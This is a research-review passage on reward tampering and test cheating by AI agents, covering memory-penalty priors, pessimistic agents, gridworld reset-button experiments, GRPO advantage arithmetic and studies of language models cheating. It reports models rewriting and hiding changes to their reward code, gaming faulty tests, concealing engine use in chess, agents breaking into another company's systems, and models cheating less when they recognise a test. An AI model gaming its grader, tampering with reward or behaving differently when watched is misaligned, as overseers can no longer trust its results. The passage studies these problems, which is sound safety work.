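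Their prior penalizes world models for the memory they use during an episode. Each model has a fixed number of memory cells for that period, and each cell multiplies the model's prior weight by a constant factor below 1. Memory used between episodes is unlimited and not penalized. An accurate model can therefore treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and work out afterwards what happened there. A model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards has to simulate those events before it can produce the rewards, which should take more cells. With a factor of 0.1, 20 extra cells make a model 10²⁰ times less probable. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) revises the prior to also penalize the number of internal states in a model's program, because doubling that number is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

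The agent plans with the single most probable model, so the size of M again makes no difference to whether it acts on a leak. If a no-leak model has a weight of 60 percent and a leak model 40 percent, the agent ignores the leak, and if the weights are reversed, it acts as if the leak were certain. The prior therefore only has to prevent a leak model from becoming the most probable one, and doesn't have to make credence fall faster than 1/M.

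Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the agent eventually plans only with models in which it can't raise its reward through the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can raise its reward this way needs more memory than the true model.

The evidence for that assumption is thin. For each of ten tasks on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among the programs with above-median scores. Tasks with more state variables tended to have larger networks. The network was 8 units wide for a task with three variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24. But programmers chose these sizes without trying to find the minimum, and the programs may not have modeled their environments at all. Cohen and colleagues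 call the evidence preliminary and suggest comparing a task with a larger one that fully contains it, which would be closer to what the proof assumes.

### Can evidence bring the leak back?

Evidence can overcome any prior probability above zero, so a skeptical prior might only delay tampering. In the sealed room, however, the agent may never get that evidence. Its two hypotheses about the memory differ only in what would happen if someone altered it, so an agent that never alters it doesn't learn which hypothesis is correct.

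A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's forum post about an earlier version of the design, argued that the proof didn't need a special prior, because each time the agent acts on a false leak hypothesis, the hypothesis makes a wrong prediction and loses weight, so the agent can do this only a limited number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on the agent behaving dangerously in the meantime. The commenter wasn't convinced that the prior provided one, because many things other than memory could cause similar trouble.

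If the leak is real, so that altering the memory does raise the agent's reward, the true model is itself a leak model and the assumption behind the proof fails. The agent may still leave the memory alone, because a false model that needs fewer cells fits its experience as well as the true one does. But if a hardware fault once raises a stored reward and the agent observes the result, that observation refutes the false model, and the agent may begin to take the leak into account in its plans. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

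A pessimist with a high enough β is less vulnerable to this. Its disaster model only has to be plausible, even if it is unlikely or false. Learning that a route exists doesn't make the model less plausible, as long as nobody has used the route.

The proof for the sealed room covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there.

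### What caution costs

An agent that avoids anything new could be safe but useless. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They rely on the mentor to keep their agent useful. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor in proportion to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. A suspected leak can therefore make the agent ask for help more often, if it thinks the mentor might exploit the leak.

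Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1 and choosing tails earns 0.5. The mentor flips a fair coin each time and averages 0.75, while the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks, since people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, but they have not proved this.

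These results don't show how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter note that the usual bounds on losses are impossible in general environments, because these can contain traps that the agent can't escape. The agent is also cautious about good surprises. A β high enough to prevent an obscure form of tampering also discourages the agent from being the first to do anything else whose disaster model has at least as much weight as the one for tampering, including making a useful discovery. And the calculations are practical only when the agent considers a very simple set of models.

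### Fear of losing reward

Pessimism might also give an agent a new reason to tamper. An agent that plans for the worst may secure the reward channel to guard against losing its reward. Suppose honest work returns 10 in a model with 95 percent of the weight and 2 in a model with the other 5 percent, in which people soon switch the agent off. Securing the channel returns 8 in both. An agent that maximizes expected return does the honest work, which is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. A pessimist with β = 0.99 keeps both models and secures the channel, because the worst case is then 8, compared with 2 for honest work.

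A higher β can solve this problem if securing the channel would be unprecedented. The agent then also keeps a disaster model in which it gets no reward after securing the channel. This lowers the worst case for securing the channel from 8 to 0, so the agent does its task instead, which has a worst case of 2. Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that, with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − β)/D, an unprecedented event is useless to the agent as a means to reward.

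The result doesn't cover protective measures that have a precedent. If the mentor has often locked the server room or copied the reward records, the agent has already seen that reward continues afterwards, so it may take these steps itself whenever it predicts a loss. A new combination of familiar steps is still unprecedented, but the model that predicts disaster from it may have very little weight. A designer who considers only simple attacks when setting β could set it too low to stop a complicated one.

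## Do trained agents tamper only a little when the incentive is small?

The switching point, the quantilizer's guarantee and the pessimist's caution all concern agents that choose plans by calculating what they are worth. Most reinforcement learning instead lets an agent act, records the reward, and adjusts the agent so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely. The resulting policy depends on which rewards the agent happened to collect, and it can be far from optimal. A trained agent may therefore ignore an incentive that would determine an optimal agent's behavior, or fail at its task because of an incentive that would barely affect an optimal agent.

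Several experiments are relevant to this question, but none varies the leak strength ε. They instead vary how much the agent gives up by tampering, whether a tampering action is available, or what a language model knows about how its work will be judged.

### Reward that an agent has never received

The main objection is that reward shapes an agent during training but need not become its goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes this objection in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", as do the critics of Cohen's argument. A robot trained to bring diamonds to a goal area may simply head for diamonds, without representing reward at all. If it never stepped on a parameter tile during training, reward never reinforced doing so, and the reward it could collect there has no effect on it. This would be true even if tampering were certain to work and the seized return were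 10³⁰⁸.

The objection is weaker against a system that can reason about its own scoring. A language model's training data includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, and the model can sometimes read the program that will grade its work. It may therefore act on a way of influencing its reward that it has never used but can work out from this information.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models do this. They agree with Turner that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

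Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different collection of invented documents. One collection described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

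The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

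The two copies differed only in the documents they had read, so the gap came from their beliefs about the grader, not from different experience of reward. However, the documents stated the grader's preference as fact. Højmark and colleagues did not test documents saying the grader might reward a broken promise, so their results don't show how a model would respond to a 1 percent chance. The models were also trying to satisfy a grader, not to take control of one. Agents can go further to learn about a grader. After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, the evaluator METR judged in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

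### A reset button worth almost nothing

Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes an experiment with simpler agents in which tampering is easy but hardly worth doing. Metoyer trained the agents on a grid where they have to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly earns a reward of almost 1.

To help the agents learn, Metoyer added a second reward based on three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the matching event happens. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of its needs. The second reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, so it is negative when the drive rises.

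This extra reward has a cap. Over an episode of m steps it adds up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₘ₋₁ − Dₘ) = D₀ − Dₘ,

because everything between the first term and the last cancels out. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the final drive can't be negative. No agent can therefore get more than 0.75 from its needs, and discounting doesn't raise the limit.

Some of the agents also had a tampering action, a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start brings the full 0.75 at once. But an agent that solves the task satisfies most of its needs along the way, so the button adds little to its return. Metoyer calculated the gain on a smaller grid, with the need for new views left out. The button raised the best possible return by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly and by 0.048 when they grew faster.

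An optimal agent presses the button once or twice and still solves the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of at most 0.75, while one that presses the button and then solves the task could get at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts of the full grid.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training. Half the runs used normalization, which rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience to have the same spread.

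| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which requires unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they solved all 20 runs without the button and none with it. The button was worth at most a few percent of the optimal return, but adding it eliminated almost all of the agents' successes.

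The agents' behavior stayed close to random, though. A policy that picks among the seven actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1.95, and the median entropy of the agents with the button was between 1.84 and 1.94 in all four settings. They pressed the button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for a random policy, and pressed it less often than random when needs grew slowly. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six or seven. The result is better described as a failure to learn the task than as learned tampering.

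Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the frequent small rewards from the button may have kept the agents from learning from the rare reward at the goal. Even an agent that acts almost at random presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, and the trained agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75. All but one of the 80 agents with the button reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 27,000 steps, but most did so by chance and never learned to repeat it.

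The extra reward helped agents solve the task when there was no button. With normalization on and needs that grew slowly, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the extra reward added, and 1 of 20 with both the extra reward and the button.

Agents without the button sometimes learned an exploit that made them worse off. When needs grew quickly, some agents kept picking up the key and dropping it again, since each pickup satisfied a need. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended with this habit, and the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. Agents trained at a growth rate of 1/20 had an average discounted return of −0.94, although every sampled layout had a solution that returned at least 0.97. An optimal agent would have had no incentive to behave like this. At a growth rate of 1/40, the habit appeared in 27 of 60 runs with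 normalization and in none of 60 without it, so it depended on a detail of the learning algorithm that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

### A price for each press

Metoyer then penalized the agents for pressing the button, using slowly growing needs and normalization. For an optimal agent on the small grid, the threshold is 0.0114, as mentioned earlier.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing | Runs with at least one press per episode |
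|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.01, an optimal agent gains only about 0.001 by pressing the button once, yet the trained agents failed to solve the task in 17 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved it every time, which surprised Metoyer, who had predicted they would solve it in about 3 runs. They still learned more slowly than without the button.

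The abrupt recovery resembles the jump at the switching point in the basic model, and the calculated switching point lies between the two penalties tested. But Metoyer tested no penalty in between, so the change could have come anywhere in a tenfold range. That range also contains a threshold unrelated to the optimal policy. An agent that acts at random presses the button on one step in seven. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a penalty of p per press reduces its discounted reward over an episode by about 100p/7, which is 0.14 when p is 0.01 and 1.4 when p is 0.1. The most it can gain from its needs is 0.75, so once the penalty is above about 0.05, random pressing loses more reward than the agent can gain. A penalty of 0.1 might therefore have worked because it sharply reduced the reward from near-random behavior, not because it exceeded the optimal agent's switching point.

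### Searched rewards and more capable agents

A developer can let a program search for a reward that helps agents learn, rather than design one by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a reward found this way resists tampering. The rewards again depended on needs, now tied to four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The search adjusted how much each need counted, how far an event lowered it, and how quickly it grew back. It kept the rewards that helped agents succeed on two training tasks.

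The selected reward helped agents on both tasks and on a third that the search had not used. Metoyer then retrained agents on the key-and-door task with a free reset button, which had not existed during the search. Their average success rate over all of training fell from 83 to 14 percent, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. In separate runs, agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 29 percent.

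Here too, the agents with the button behaved fairly randomly, and near the end of training they pressed it on about 8 percent of steps, less often than a random policy would. The search could not have favored rewards that are robust to the button, because no candidate was ever tested with one. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for the search, but this would not help with a hidden route.

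A more capable learner might avoid this kind of failure, but it may also be better at finding exploits. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed in 2022 that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with sharp transitions. In the basic model, a gradual increase in ε or M can push an agent past its switching point, which may explain these transitions. But they could also occur because only agents above some level of skill find the exploit in training.

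### How one success can take over

Whether training strengthens tampering depends on which attempts the agent happens to make and on how the algorithm compares their rewards. The calculation is simple for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. The model answers the same prompt G times, and each answer receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

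advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose G − 1 answers do the task honestly and all receive the same reward, h. One answer tampers successfully and receives h + Δ. The group average is then h + Δ/G, and the standard deviation is Δ√(G − 1)/G. The tampering answer has an advantage of

(Δ − Δ/G) / (Δ√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

The gain Δ cancels out, so in a group of 16, the tampering answer has an advantage of about 3.9 whether tampering gains 0.01 or a million, and each honest answer has an advantage of about −0.26. Programs often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so gains that are small compared with this constant count for less.

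As tampering becomes more common, several answers in a group may succeed. If k of them do, each has an advantage of

√((G − k) / k).

This falls to 1 when half the answers tamper and reaches zero only when all of them do. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward tampering until hardly any honest answers are left, even if the extra reward is very small.

Training can't directly reinforce a way of tampering that never appears in the model's answers, however much reward it would get. Suppose training uses 10,000 prompts with 16 answers each. If one answer in 1,000 tampers successfully, the model will have about 160 successes to learn from. If only one in 10 million does, there is a 98 percent chance that no success ever occurs. Reducing the leak strength makes successes rarer, but so does anything else that keeps the model from attempting to tamper.

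Failed attempts matter as well. Suppose again that all honest answers receive h, that exactly one answer in the group tries to tamper, and that a failure costs it some amount c. By the same calculation, the failed attempt has an advantage of −√(G − 1), whatever the size of c. If attempts succeed with probability ε, their average advantage is

ε√(G − 1) − (1 − ε)√(G − 1) = (2ε − 1)√(G − 1).

This is positive only if more than half of the attempts succeed. With h = 10, c = 1 and a seized return of a million, an agent that maximizes expected return starts tampering at a leak strength ε of about one in a million. Under the same conditions, GRPO on average discourages attempts until ε exceeds 50 percent.

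This protection disappears if a failed attempt doesn't lower the reward. All G rewards in the group are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the failure. Only successful attempts affect training, so training strengthens tampering at any leak strength, provided that at least one attempt succeeds.

Honest rewards usually vary, so the size of gains and losses matters again. Suppose honest rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the group size G is 16, and a failed attempt to tamper loses 0.1. A failed attempt then has an average advantage of only about −0.1, while a success that gains 990 has an advantage of almost 3.9. Training makes attempts more frequent once roughly 2.5 percent of them succeed, whereas an agent that maximized expected return would start at about 0.01 percent. Raising the gain to a million would lower the return-maximizing agent's threshold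 a thousandfold but leave the training threshold almost unchanged, because no single answer's advantage can exceed √(G − 1). Normalization thus limits how much a seized channel can affect training, much as a cap on reward does. A success that gains only 0.01 is too small to stand out from the ordinary variation between honest answers.

These averages cover all attempts, but a model that can recognize when an attempt is likely to work may learn to tamper only then. *Satisfied, Not Solving* also raises the possibility that a signal the model can fill itself could crowd out a rare task reward under GRPO, as it may have done in the gridworld, but the paper's experiments did not test this.

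### Tampering that training never rewarded

What language models learn on some tasks can lead them to tamper in ways that training never rewarded. In an early example, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), models occasionally rewrote their own reward functions. The training tasks progressed from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work, but the researchers never trained the models in the setting where they could change their reward code.

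The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those trials it also hid the change. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

A rate of 45 in 32,768 is about 0.14 percent, but GRPO could amplify it. At that rate, about one in 12 groups of 64 answers would contain at least one case of tampering. The experiment did not test whether GRPO would amplify the rate, because the researchers never rewarded the model for changing its reward code. They had also deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks and told the model that it was in training, so the rate doesn't indicate how often a model would tamper in ordinary use.

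### One accepted cheat

Much of the recent evidence concerns cheating on tests, which exploits a flaw in the grading without necessarily altering it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code, which would fail the faulty test, or report the problem. It could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

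When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this sentence, and team members cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it.

After the first round, the agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

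| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat had by far the largest effect. Each accepted cheat is evidence that cheating works, so varying their number comes close to varying how strong the agent believes the leak is. But Vaid didn't measure those beliefs, and an accepted cheat also gives the agent working code to imitate and suggests that the team tolerates cheating.

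A further experiment makes the results harder to explain by the chance of success alone. An AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all the others as rejected, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat marked as rejected still cheated. In the basic model, even a tiny chance of success is enough to motivate cheating if a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so an agent that cared only about acceptance might have had nothing to lose by cheating.

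Other agents in the same position behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents where the cheat carried no label, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, only 18 of 84 did, although the tests still worked the same way. A similar warning did much less once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents still cheated.

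### The same payoff with different instructions

A small chess experiment shows even more clearly that behavior can change while the payoff stays the same. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test would evaluate its ability to play chess against a strong program. Only a win scored a point. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine use in its final message.

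Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The model stopped using the engine and lost all five games. With "your ability" replaced by "your own reasoning" in the prompt, the model used the engine in 1 of 10 games and lost the other nine. The clearer description of the task led the model to give up nearly certain wins, even though neither version explicitly prohibited the engine and a win still scored 1 and a loss 0.

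Hoang concludes that the original behavior may have come from an ambiguous instruction rather than a decision to break a rule. A commenter replied that users need to know in advance that a model will do what they mean, whereas Hoang found the short wording by testing dozens of prompts. Clear instructions also don't always work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports an 80 percent cheating rate on one task under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent, and asking for methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95 percent.

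### Lower rates in newer models

Some of the newest models rarely cheat on tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety evaluations, reports how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In reports from November 2026, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

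Rates from different tests are hard to compare. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which includes opportunities to tamper with evaluation functions, found cheating rates from 0 percent, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9 percent across 13 models. A low rate also isn't enough to tell whether a model had little to gain by cheating, failed to notice the opportunity, or noticed it and declined.

A model may also decline to tamper because it recognizes the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for Fable 5.1. When a line added to the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, at 53 percent.

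Across a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. However, when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap, the model tailored its solution to the test data and moved an unusual amount of work outside the function the test measured.
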